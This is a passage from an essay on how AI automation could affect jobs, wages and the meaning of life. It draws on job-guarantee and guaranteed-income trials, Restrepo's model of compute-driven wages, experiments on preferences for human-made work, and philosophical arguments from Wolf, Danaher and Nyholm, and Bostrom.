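From October 2020 to March 2024, every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months could get a job after about eight weeks of training. Some worked for ordinary employers, who received a wage subsidy. Most of the others joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month for full-time work, and the organisers adapted them to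 people's health and hours. Nobody refused a job, although people could do so without losing their benefits.

To measure the effects, Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by characteristics such as age, sex and education. They randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early group had jobs and the other group was still waiting, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

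| Outcome | Early group | Waiting group | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | Borderline |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | No |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | No |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | No |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | No |

The early group also showed no clear improvement in physical health, anxiety or depression. Kasy and Lehner's later policy brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), reports large improvements in time structure, activity, social contact, collective purpose and recognition. The randomised comparison supports this for recognition and perhaps activity. Differences in the other three also favoured the early group, but they could be due to chance because only about 40 people completed the survey.

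Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. They found slightly larger gains in wellbeing and status, and most of the programme's benefits lasted into the following year. But only about a third of the people they approached in those towns answered the survey. The programme nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the municipality, with no sign that it took jobs from other residents.

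The early group also had a higher average income, at €1,280 a month compared with €888 in the waiting group. Fryer, who blamed the harm of unemployment on lack of money, could attribute much of the improvement to the extra €392. The experiment in the Rohingya refugee camp better separates the effects of work from those of pay, but its participants lived in conditions very unlike those of a rich country.

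During the Depression, the United States ran a far larger programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed three million young men between 1933 and 1942. They lived in rural camps and worked on parks, forests and irrigation. They earned $30 a month, of which $25 went to their families. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) found that a year of service raised lifetime earnings by 5.2% and added about a year of life, although men who served longer did no better in the job market at first.

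Aizer and colleagues couldn't find a suitable comparison group of men who never enrolled, so they compared longer and shorter stays among about 25,000 recruits in Colorado and New Mexico. This comparison could be biased if healthier or more capable men stayed longer. But many men left for arbitrary reasons, and the results hardly changed when the researchers corrected for this possible bias with data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern programme modelled on the camps.

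The camps also gave poor and often undernourished men regular meals, housing and medical care. Aizer and colleagues think these probably explain much of the benefit. Their study is therefore good evidence for helping poor young men in a depression, but we can learn little from it about whether a job gives purpose to someone whose needs are already met.

### What cash changed

By contrast, a basic income gives people money and leaves them to find their own structure and purpose. Chan and colleagues call purely material support "highly insufficient", but they left basic-income studies out of their review, partly because most recipients still work. Several of these studies are randomised trials, so they test the effects of giving people money more directly.

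*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois run with the research organisation OpenResearch. The trial gave 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, which raised their household income by about 40%. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers the participants' health, and *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) covers family life. The employment figures below come from a January 2026 revision.

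| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 a month, compared with $50 |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the labour market | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Working hours | Down 1 to 2 hours a week |
| Income apart from the payments | Down about $1,800 a year |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Wellbeing | Better in the first year, then no different |
| Stress and access to food | Much better at first, but the gains were short-lived |
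| Physical health | No improvement |
| Parenting | More spending on children and closer supervision, by parents' own account |

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. But some recipients made large changes that the average doesn't show. In OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a father called Nathan describes cutting his 50-hour week in half to fish, garden and fix cars with his four-year-old son.

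OpenResearch found that cash recipients rated the importance of work about 2% higher than the control group did, and were more likely to support requiring people to work in return for public health insurance. One recipient, Kenzie, had felt like "a little bit of a failure" for relying on relatives, and used some of the money to train for a better job. The 2% difference is small, but it suggests that a few years of cash won't be enough to free people from the expectation that they should work.

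A German trial had much better results. It paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years and found essentially no effect on whether they worked. Their mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose all improved greatly, and much of the gain lasted after the payments stopped. They saved more, gave more to others, saw more of their friends and slept longer. In their policy brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner attribute the improvement to recipients' greater sense of control over their lives.

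Kasy and Lehner think other trials found weaker effects because the payments were less generous or less predictable. Predictability can't explain much of the difference from the OpenResearch trial, which also paid a fixed sum every month for three years. Differences between the recipients may matter more. The American recipients all had low incomes, while the German recipients came from the wider population and had fewer disadvantages to overcome.

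Some other American trials don't match OpenResearch's results either. In a trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients still had less mental distress and better sleep after two years, according to *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026). Across 30 randomised trials with results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Only four of those trials paid at least 500 people, though, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight than most.

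The German result suggests that money can add to people's sense of purpose. But most recipients in both countries kept working, so the trials mainly show what happens when people have a job and extra money. They also lasted only three years. Someone with a secure income for life, like Dorota, might feel freer to make long-term plans, or might miss work more as the years went by.

### Volunteering and other substitutes

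Volunteering may provide some of what a job does, apart from the wage. Chan and colleagues report that among older adults it is associated with higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better physical and cognitive health. The benefits appear at about one hour a week and increase little beyond two. They are larger when people do a variety of things and feel appreciated.

Healthy, sociable people find it easier to volunteer, so some of the apparent benefits of volunteering may be causes of it. The same is true of hobbies, which researchers have linked to better mental health and slower decline in old age. Too much of a useful activity can be harmful. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, but those who become a child's main carer often suffer from the strain, grandfathers more than grandmothers.

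If an hour or two a week is enough, people might get much of the benefit from far less than a full-time job. But most of the evidence comes from older people, many of whom already have a settled routine and a respected place in society. A 30-year-old who had never worked might need far more. Dorota's two hospital calls a month could still do her more good than their length suggests, especially if the doctors show that they value the calls.

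## What useful work remains when machines can do everything

The hospital calls Dorota to interpret because its AI system handles one dialect badly. Even if the system came to interpret every dialect better than she does, the standard economic view is that she would still have something useful to offer. Economists measure a worker's contribution by how much less the economy would produce without her, and by that measure people can contribute even when machines are better at everything.

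Susskind gives three reasons why paid work might survive even if machines can do everything. Machines may be worth more doing something else, customers may prefer a person, and people may think it wrong to leave some decisions to a machine. He doesn't think any of these reasons is secure.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose Dorota can translate two pages or take one patient's medical history in an hour, while an AI system can translate 100 pages or take 20 histories. The system is 50 times as fast as Dorota at translating but only 20 times as fast at taking histories. Economists say Dorota has a comparative advantage in taking histories, although she is slower at both tasks.

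If she spends an eight-hour day on histories, she takes eight and gives up translating 16 pages. That saves the system 24 minutes, enough to translate 40 pages. The hospital ends up with the same number of histories and 24 more translated pages. David Ricardo used this reasoning to explain trade between countries. Susskind applies it to the footballer Lionel Messi, who should stick to football even if he were also the world's fastest knitter.

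Susskind calls this the general equilibrium limit to automation, because it depends on how wages and the price of machines adjust to each other. But the wage could be very low. Dorota's day of work saves the hospital 24 minutes of machine time. If that time costs $100 an hour, her work is worth $40 a day, or $5 an hour. If the price drops to $10, her work is worth 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage gives her something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on the pay. Susskind makes this objection himself, and notes that economic models differ on whether wages would rise or collapse.

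### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages as the supply of machines grows. He is an economist at Yale and has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

In his model, the economy's output depends on many kinds of work, and either people or computers can do each kind. The amount of work of kind w that gets done is:

X(w) = L(w) + Q(w) / a(w)

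L(w) is the human labour that goes into w, Q(w) is the compute (computing capacity), and a(w) is the number of units of compute needed to replace one unit of labour. For example, if a(w) is 10, 20 hours of labour and 50 units of compute do as much work as 25 hours of labour.

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. Firms still wouldn't automate everything, because some tasks would take more compute than they are worth.

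He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work has value too, but the economy can keep growing without any more of it. He suggests art, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Comparative advantage wouldn't leave any bottleneck work entirely to people. In his slides for the paper, Restrepo explains why with an example in which AI systems bake all the bread and people make all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows but the supply of wine doesn't. Eventually an extra bottle is worth so much more than an extra loaf that some compute is better used to make wine. People can still make wine, but the machines now make it too. People may still do some supplementary work alone,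 because producing more of it wouldn't be worth the compute.

The price of compute then sets the wage. If it takes 10 units of compute to reproduce an hour of someone's work, and each unit costs $3, no employer will pay more than $30 for the hour. Competition between employers keeps the wage from settling below $30, because hiring the worker frees $30 worth of compute for other uses. Some supplementary work has not been automated because the people who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them.

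In the model, the value of a unit of compute becomes constant in the long run, so wages level off while the amount of compute keeps growing. If wages level off at $30 an hour and people work 100 hours in total, they earn $3,000 however much more compute is added.

| Units of compute | Income from compute | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $27,000 | $3,000 | 10% |
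| 99,000 | $297,000 | $3,000 | 1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the computers. If compute grows without limit, labour's share tends to zero.

Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, labour's share would be too small to measure. That point seems a long way off, since he puts current capacity at about 10²¹, based on an estimate for early 2023, equivalent to at most 100,000 human brains.

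### Why people would not be missed

Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with such AI "we would not be missed". In the last row of the table, if half the workers stopped working, output would fall by $1,500, or 0.5%. That equals those workers' earnings, so nobody else would be poorer.

Today people's jobs depend on each other. If half the country's electricians and lorry drivers stayed at home, hospitals and shops would lose far more than those workers' wages. In Restrepo's model, machines already do part of every essential job and can take on the rest, so human labour adds only a little to total output.

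Dorota could therefore earn as much as before, or more, without doing anything that others would miss. Her work would add $30 an hour to output, but her employer would pay her the same $30, so in the strict sense she would contribute almost nothing. That is already true of many individual workers, because an employer who loses one also saves a wage and can usually hire someone else. In Restrepo's model, it also becomes true of workers as a group.

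People also contribute by paying taxes. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) treats contribution as a separate problem from sharing out income, because most people now contribute to the "collective pot" through work and taxes. In the last row of the table, a 30% tax on wages would raise only $900 in an economy of $300,000.

### Whether wages would hold up

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and produced everything in the old way. They would earn the old wages there. If those were higher than the new wages, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the new wages must be at least as high on average.

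Many people could still lose while the average rises. In the model, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with her skill could do.

The people in the zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. But a worker who rents her home could still be worse off, because she would receive none of the income from land.

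Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) take this objection further in *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper. They argue that shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however capable AI becomes. For Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

They also question Restrepo's comparison of an economy with no AI to one in which AI can do everything, because today's workers are somewhere in between. These workers may have gained from partial automation and could lose from the rest, particularly since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work adds.

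Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing at its past rate. Microprocessor performance improved 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They cite a study of computer vision that estimated employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Their own figures for language models suggest that costs fall faster. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, and more efficient hardware added another 45-fold increase. Together, those gains would cut the cost of a given level of performance by more than three-quarters a year. That rate may not last, but it makes a delay of decades less likely for work that language models can do.

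How abruptly automation affects workers depends on how much compute is available. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If it is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as a machine can do it, and wages change abruptly. People whose skills machines still lack can earn much more for a while. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, sees a similar pattern in data centre construction, where workers earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than on other building projects. But building booms tend to raise builders' pay anyway, so this is weak evidence for the model.

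### What people pay for a human hand

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best medical AI because it lacked a human touch. Susskind thinks people want the human touch itself in some tasks, which he calls the preference limit. A dying person may want company from someone who can feel their distress, and a machine that only recognises distress can't offer that. Susskind himself objects to this limit on the grounds that tastes change, and that few people would insist on a human doctor however much better the machines became.

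People say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same paintings or music lower when they thought a machine had made them. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey of 70 students, 73% said they would pay more for creative work made by a person.

But when researchers ask for real payments, the preference often shrinks or disappears. In a 2025 experiment reported in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story to assess, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought it was by an AI rated it lower but were willing to pay as much, and do as much work, to finish reading it. Almost 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story, according to an article in Stuff.

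The results for music were different. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human ones. When told that a song was AI-generated, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. This effect of disclosure came mainly from pop listeners. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the label made no difference to people's ratings.

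The most thorough test, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), set up a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Some of them designed games with an AI coding agent, changing and testing them over three rounds. A language model also designed games on its own, from one prompt and with no chance to test them. Customers then bid real money to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version.

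In the first study, customers bid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. In a later study, games by professionals from creative industries also sold for less than the AI's. But amateurs had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

Customers bid about the same for a game whether or not they were told who had designed it. Across the studies, they bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The change from 6.8 to 6.0 cents could easily be due to chance. Customers who weren't told couldn't distinguish the two kinds of game, so they hadn't guessed the designer. In one version, telling customers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

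The games were cheap and people played them for about a minute, so the result may not apply to a wedding singer or a favourite novelist. The human designers had also used AI, so customers were choosing between a person working with AI and an AI working alone. Someone who wanted purely human work might have cared little for either.

People may value a work's rarity more when a human made it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports an experiment with physical art prints in which being the only copy raised bids by 44% for human-made prints but by only 21% for AI-generated ones. He and his co-author Graelin Mandel think that any use of AI makes a work seem easy to reproduce. A computer game is easy to copy whoever designs it, so it has little of this rarity.

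These experiments all involved goods, and the evidence that people prefer human service is more anecdotal. Imas's main example is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seating with persuading customers to stay. But customers may have disliked those particular machines and procedures, and a much better machine might not have driven them away.

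### Whether the preference could support many jobs

Imas expects such preferences to support what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had recently appointed him its director of AGI economics. He argues that when machines make ordinary goods cheap, people have more to spend on education, care, hospitality and art. When farming became far more productive, Americans didn't spend all the gains on food, and most farm workers' descendants found work outside farming.

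The economist Philip Trammell tests this idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a formula that favours Imas, in which K is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L is the amount of human-made goods:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Human-made goods can take up a growing share of spending even if they provide at most one unit of satisfaction and machine-made goods provide up to ten. Each additional good of either kind adds less satisfaction than the last, and only the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing. If the quantity of human-made goods stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods rises from 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods rises from about 52% to 99%, because people then have so many machine-made goods that they would pay almost nothing for another.

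Trammell doubts this will happen, because the formula leaves out new inventions. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up under a fifth today, because companies kept inventing other drinks. AI could invent new products much faster.

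He also points out that human services use the customer's time. Even a free concert takes up an evening, which people might prefer to spend on far better machine-made entertainment. He expects the taste for human work to slow, but not stop, the fall in labour's share of income.

Imas replies that he is making the narrower claim that relational work could remain a substantial part of the economy even if labour's share fell. Such work already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. Trammell's figures look very different because he counts arts, entertainment and recreation, a sector that makes up 1.1% of US output and whose wages make up less than 0.6%.

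Those figures differ because Imas counts nurses, teachers and waiters. Most of them have jobs today because no machine can do the work as well. We can't tell from current spending how many customers would still pay for a person once a machine could. The experiment with computer games suggests the number could be much smaller than Imas expects, though people may feel differently about a nurse than about a game designer.

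Restrepo is sceptical about art and sport too. Even if everyone valued some form of human art enormously, he expects it to provide growing wages for only a few people.

### Work that people think a machine shouldn't do

Some people would object to a machine sentencing a defendant even if the machine judged cases better than any human. Susskind calls this the moral limit. They may think that only a person can be responsible for such a decision, or that a defendant deserves to be judged by a fellow human.

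The strength of this limit depends on the reason for it. Someone who wants a human judge because judges can explain their decisions should change their mind if a machine explains its decisions better. Someone who thinks only a person has the right to pass sentence has no such reason to change their mind, but Susskind expects even this view to come under pressure as machines' results improve.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations today, and for 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. A summary from Victoria University of Wellington adds that most resistance was about how well machines would perform, and that people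 found automation morally repugnant in only a narrow set of occupations.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and the experiment with the short story showed how far people's stated attitudes can differ from their choices. But moral objections may last longer than consumer tastes, because a society can write them into law. A law could require a human judge even if most defendants would pick the machine. Such a law might not preserve many jobs, though, since one judge could approve a machine's work on thousands of cases.

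### Whether the worker would feel useful

Suppose the hospital's AI system has learned the dialect, but an elderly patient still asks for Dorota because she wants a person beside her when she hears the diagnosis. Dorota provides human company, which the system can't, and the patient would miss it. Another interpreter could do the same, but most workers today could also be replaced by a colleague. Dorota is making a contribution even in the strict sense, and she has good reason to feel that she is.

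Imas thinks much of the demand for human work will come from people's wish to have what others can't. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. Part of the pleasure such customers get from a worker's goods comes from other people going without, so her work may add less to overall wellbeing than her pay suggests.

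Work that survives for moral reasons can also be hollow. A judge who signs whatever the machine recommends keeps the title and salary but decides nothing, while one who studies each case and sometimes overrules the machine still affects what happens to defendants. Collier, in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, is wary of a future in which people live by supplying the human touch, and thinks this prospect should make readers more sympathetic to the American work ethic.

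Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with game designers offers some evidence of how people feel when a machine can do their work. About 81% of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and most would pay to have them posted on a public website. The researchers let some of them watch the AI design a game. These designers then made more creative and polished games, but they were slightly less proud of them and would pay less to have them posted. Their enjoyment didn't clearly change.

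The drop in pride was small, borderline statistically significant, and measured within a session of about an hour. Still, it suggests that people can enjoy work after seeing a machine do it, but take less pride in the result. Designers whose customers wanted a human might not lose that pride, but in this market hardly anyone would pay extra for a human designer.

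## Whether a life needs to be useful to have meaning

The game designers who watched an AI make a game became slightly less proud of their own. Some people fear a much greater loss, in which machines do everything better and human lives no longer have a point. The argument behind this fear has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A life has meaning only if the person makes a difference that would not have come about otherwise.
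2. After transformative AI, nothing a person does makes such a difference.
3. Therefore, after transformative AI, people's lives lack meaning.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman says he dreads this outcome. He quotes Bill Gates, who wonders what purpose people would have once they had solved problems like hunger and disease. He also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has "no doubt" that people will find the jobs of the future important and satisfying, even if those jobs would look fake to us. Altman could be right about how people will feel and the argument could still be sound, because it is about whether their lives would in fact have meaning.

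### Whether meaning requires making a difference

The first premise would rule out much of the meaning that people's lives already seem to have. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biology would probably have had the theory without Darwin. A midwife who works a night shift may make little difference to whether the babies arrive safely, because a colleague would otherwise have taken the shift. Hardly anyone would call Darwin's research or the midwife's career meaningless.

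It is hard to believe that a midwife's life has less meaning in a well-staffed hospital than in an understaffed one if she does the same work with the same care. But this would follow if its meaning depended on the difference she makes when the colleague who could cover her shift would have to leave another ward short-staffed. If machines were cheap and plentiful, she would not make even that difference.

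People do want to be the one who brings about something good. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* describes two scientists, Andy and Beth, who both hope to cure cancer and compete for the same funding. On this account, someone who wants a meaningful life wants to be the person who succeeds, not only for the project to succeed. Suppose Andy gets the funding and finds the cure, but Beth would have found it just as soon. Andy has what he wanted, because he is the one who found the cure, although patients are no better off than if Beth had won the funding. He got it without making the kind of difference that the first premise demands.

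AI can still threaten authorship if machines reach results before people do. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout covers the philosopher Susan Wolf's early account of meaningless lives. One of her examples is a scientist whose life's work becomes useless because someone else announces the same result a few weeks before he would have reached it.

Persson and Savulescu (2019) offer a less demanding definition, on which a life has meaning if the person spends it deliberately creating something of value, for themselves or for someone else. By that standard, Dorota's ten-year translation of the Polish novel gives her life meaning if she or her readers get something from it, whatever the AI system could have produced. The first premise is more plausible as a claim that making a difference is one source of meaning among several. The argument would then show only that people stand to lose that source,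 which would still matter to anyone who relies on it.

### Loving what is worth loving

Many writers on AI and meaningful work start from Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007). She thinks meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which means a person has to love something worth loving and engage with it actively.

To show that love alone isn't enough, Wolf imagines a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life centres on her goldfish. She also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Taylor. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever. Taylor imagined that they take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make his life exceptionally good, but Wolf replies that the work still achieves nothing. She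 suspects that the drug leaves him worse off in one respect, because he must be either deluded about the stone or too dull to imagine anything better.

Wolf doesn't think usefulness alone is enough to give a life meaning either. She supposes that Sisyphus's stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. If Sisyphus doesn't care about this, she thinks his life has no more meaning than before.

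A person can meet all of Wolf's conditions even if someone else could do the job. She thinks people can engage with a valuable thing by creating or protecting it, but also by honouring or affirming it. The book version, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), adds that a person must be "able to do something about it or with it". A cellist can meet that condition even if a machine plays better.

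Wolf's account allows for meaning without usefulness, but a lot of what people do for the things they love is an attempt to be useful to them. Wolf describes staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter because she wants the wings to stand out at a good angle. If a machine could make better wings in a minute, her love for her daughter seems to give her a reason to use the machine and go to bed. She also says she struggles over a philosophy article because she wants the argument to be sound. Someone who cared only about soundness should let a better philosopher, human or not, write the article.

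### The achievement gap

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) describes a loss that doesn't depend on the first premise. It begins with Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He felt he would not be at the top even if he became the number one player.

Danaher and Nyholm assess achievements by four variables, and think automation threatens at least three of them.

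| What makes an achievement greater | What automation tends to do |
|---|---|
| The result is valuable | It moves people to less valuable tasks, such as maintaining machines or following their instructions |
| The person played a significant part in it, and not by luck | It gives that part to the machine |
| It cost the person effort, time or attention | It lowers the cost, or redirects the effort to less valuable tasks |
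| The person acted voluntarily | It has little direct effect, though people may have fewer jobs to choose from |

An Amazon warehouse worker may run all day along routes an algorithm planned. The work takes great effort, but the worker has little say in how to do it. People who supervise machines fare better, but even AlphaGo's designers weren't responsible for its particular winning moves. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap. They compare it with the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm and no person is clearly to blame.

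In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that such gaps may appear from the strong claim that people will have fewer chances overall to achieve things. The warehouse example supports the weak claim. To establish the strong claim, we would also have to count what people can achieve only with AI's help. Most of the people who designed games with an AI coding agent were at least moderately proud of them, and many probably could not have made one alone.

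Dorota's translation is a harder case. It is good, she wrote every sentence, it took her ten years and nobody made her do it. But Danaher and Nyholm also hold that people don't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and the AI system could have produced a version in minutes. She made the task arbitrarily harder if she only wanted English readers to have the novel, but if she wanted to work out for herself how to put it into English, there was no quicker way. Danaher and Nyholm count Lee's victories as achievements because they displayed his excellence, although they think winning at Go is neither good nor bad in itself. Dorota's translation seems to qualify as an achievement for the same reason.

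Employers could try to make up for lost achievement with more freedom, training and companionship. Danaher and Nyholm admit that this may not convince someone whose only remaining task is to staple papers together.

### From a world without jobs to a world without chores

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a much more extreme form of redundancy. He supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, then asks what they would live for. He calls their situation "post-instrumental" because nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose.

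According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom first considers "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the jobs. He thinks a society could deal with this fairly well by developing a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life.

Under "deep redundancy", machines also remove many of the reasons people have for their leisure activities. People exercise partly to stay fit, but tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. They study partly to know things, but an AI could edit the knowledge into their brains. The same applies to shopping, because a system that knew people's tastes better than they did would pick better clothes for them. It may even apply to raising children, if machine carers were more patient and skilful than parents. A leisure culture can't fully solve this problem, because people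 who could have a perfect garden overnight might wonder why they were still weeding.

These technologies don't exist, and some may never exist. But a milder form of the problem arises whenever a machine provides a shortcut to something people used to work for.

### Bostrom's replies

The Independent reports that Bostrom has "five rings of defence" against futility, the most basic of which is pleasure. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that technology could safely keep people in perfect bliss and add an overwhelming feeling that everything means something. People would then feel happy and feel that their lives had meaning, but this would not answer the redundancy argument, because a blissful person with nothing worthwhile to do is in much the same position as Taylor's contented Sisyphus.

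In rich experience, people take pleasure in things that deserve it. With improved minds, they could appreciate literature as well as a great critic does, or contemplate scientific truths that machines had discovered. Alexander notes that many scholars already spend their lives with great books, and nobody thinks those lives meaningless. Such experience keeps people connected to valuable things, although Wolf would say that passive appreciation isn't enough for meaning.

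Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for an immensely long time would run out of interesting art. But he points out that smaller pleasures renew themselves, so a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier.

People would still have a reason to use their abilities in activities they do for their own sake. If a man walks in the woods because he enjoys walking, sending a robot in his place would defeat the purpose. But this reason applies only to the part of an activity that people value in itself. If someone who runs mainly for his health could stay healthy without running, he might discover that he had never much liked it.

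Bostrom also thinks people could take on what he calls artificial purposes. Climbers who want to reach the top of Everest on foot wouldn't accept a helicopter ride instead, and AI could also design new challenges to suit each person. The philosopher Bernard Suits based his account of games on chosen obstacles like these. Training for a climb can organise years of someone's life, so chosen challenges can still give people purpose, and they bring back the possibility of failure.

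Climbing Everest doesn't restore a person's ability to contribute unless someone else has a stake in the climb. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber would make a difference to someone. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. It also looks circular, because the first person could have avoided the sadness by not making the pledge. Alexander thinks a sporting competition that a whole community cares about would be more natural. The players make a difference to people who didn't start caring just to give the players something to do.

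Ties to other people and to traditions give people ways to contribute again without any such contrivance. People can care for someone they love, or make a gift by hand to express what they feel. Alexander also discusses the book's examples of ritual and remembrance, in which a robot cannot fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her wish that they remember her.

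Besides these five defences, Bostrom questions whether meaning requires people to produce anything at all. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in a deep utopia would fail this test, but asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good. Under his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", that could be enough. If he is right, the first premise is false.

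### When only one person will do

The second premise is false if some goods depend on who provides them. How many such goods there are becomes clearer from particular cases.

Caring for a child includes many tasks that a machine might do better, such as preparing meals or noticing the first signs of an illness. But a girl who wants her father to read to her at bedtime wants him in particular, even if a machine would read better. His coming is evidence that he cares about her, which no machine's attention could be. A child whom machines had looked after since birth, though, might want the machine instead. A father has to do a fair amount of the ordinary care to become the person his daughter wants. That gives him a reason not to hand all of it over, though he could perhaps leave some of the night feeds to a machine.

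Whether a machine can keep a promise for someone depends on what that person promised. A robot can take the place of a friend who promised to get your sofa down the stairs, but not of one who promised to come and help. Suppose Dorota's grandmother left a box of letters and asked her to translate them into English for the younger cousins. If the grandmother only wanted the cousins to be able to read them, an AI system can do the job. If she wanted Dorota to read every letter and tell the cousins what was in it, only Dorota can do that.

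A widow can hire singers for her husband's funeral, but she can't hire someone to grieve in her place. Part of what honours him is that the people who loved him mourn him. Their mourning may not be a contribution, since it isn't clear that the dead can benefit from anything. Wolf's account fits mourning better, because it includes honouring what we love.

A believer who thinks God wants her worship can't delegate it either. If there is no God, her prayers reach nobody, but singing with a congregation may still help the people beside her. So how useful worship remains depends partly on whether the religion is true.

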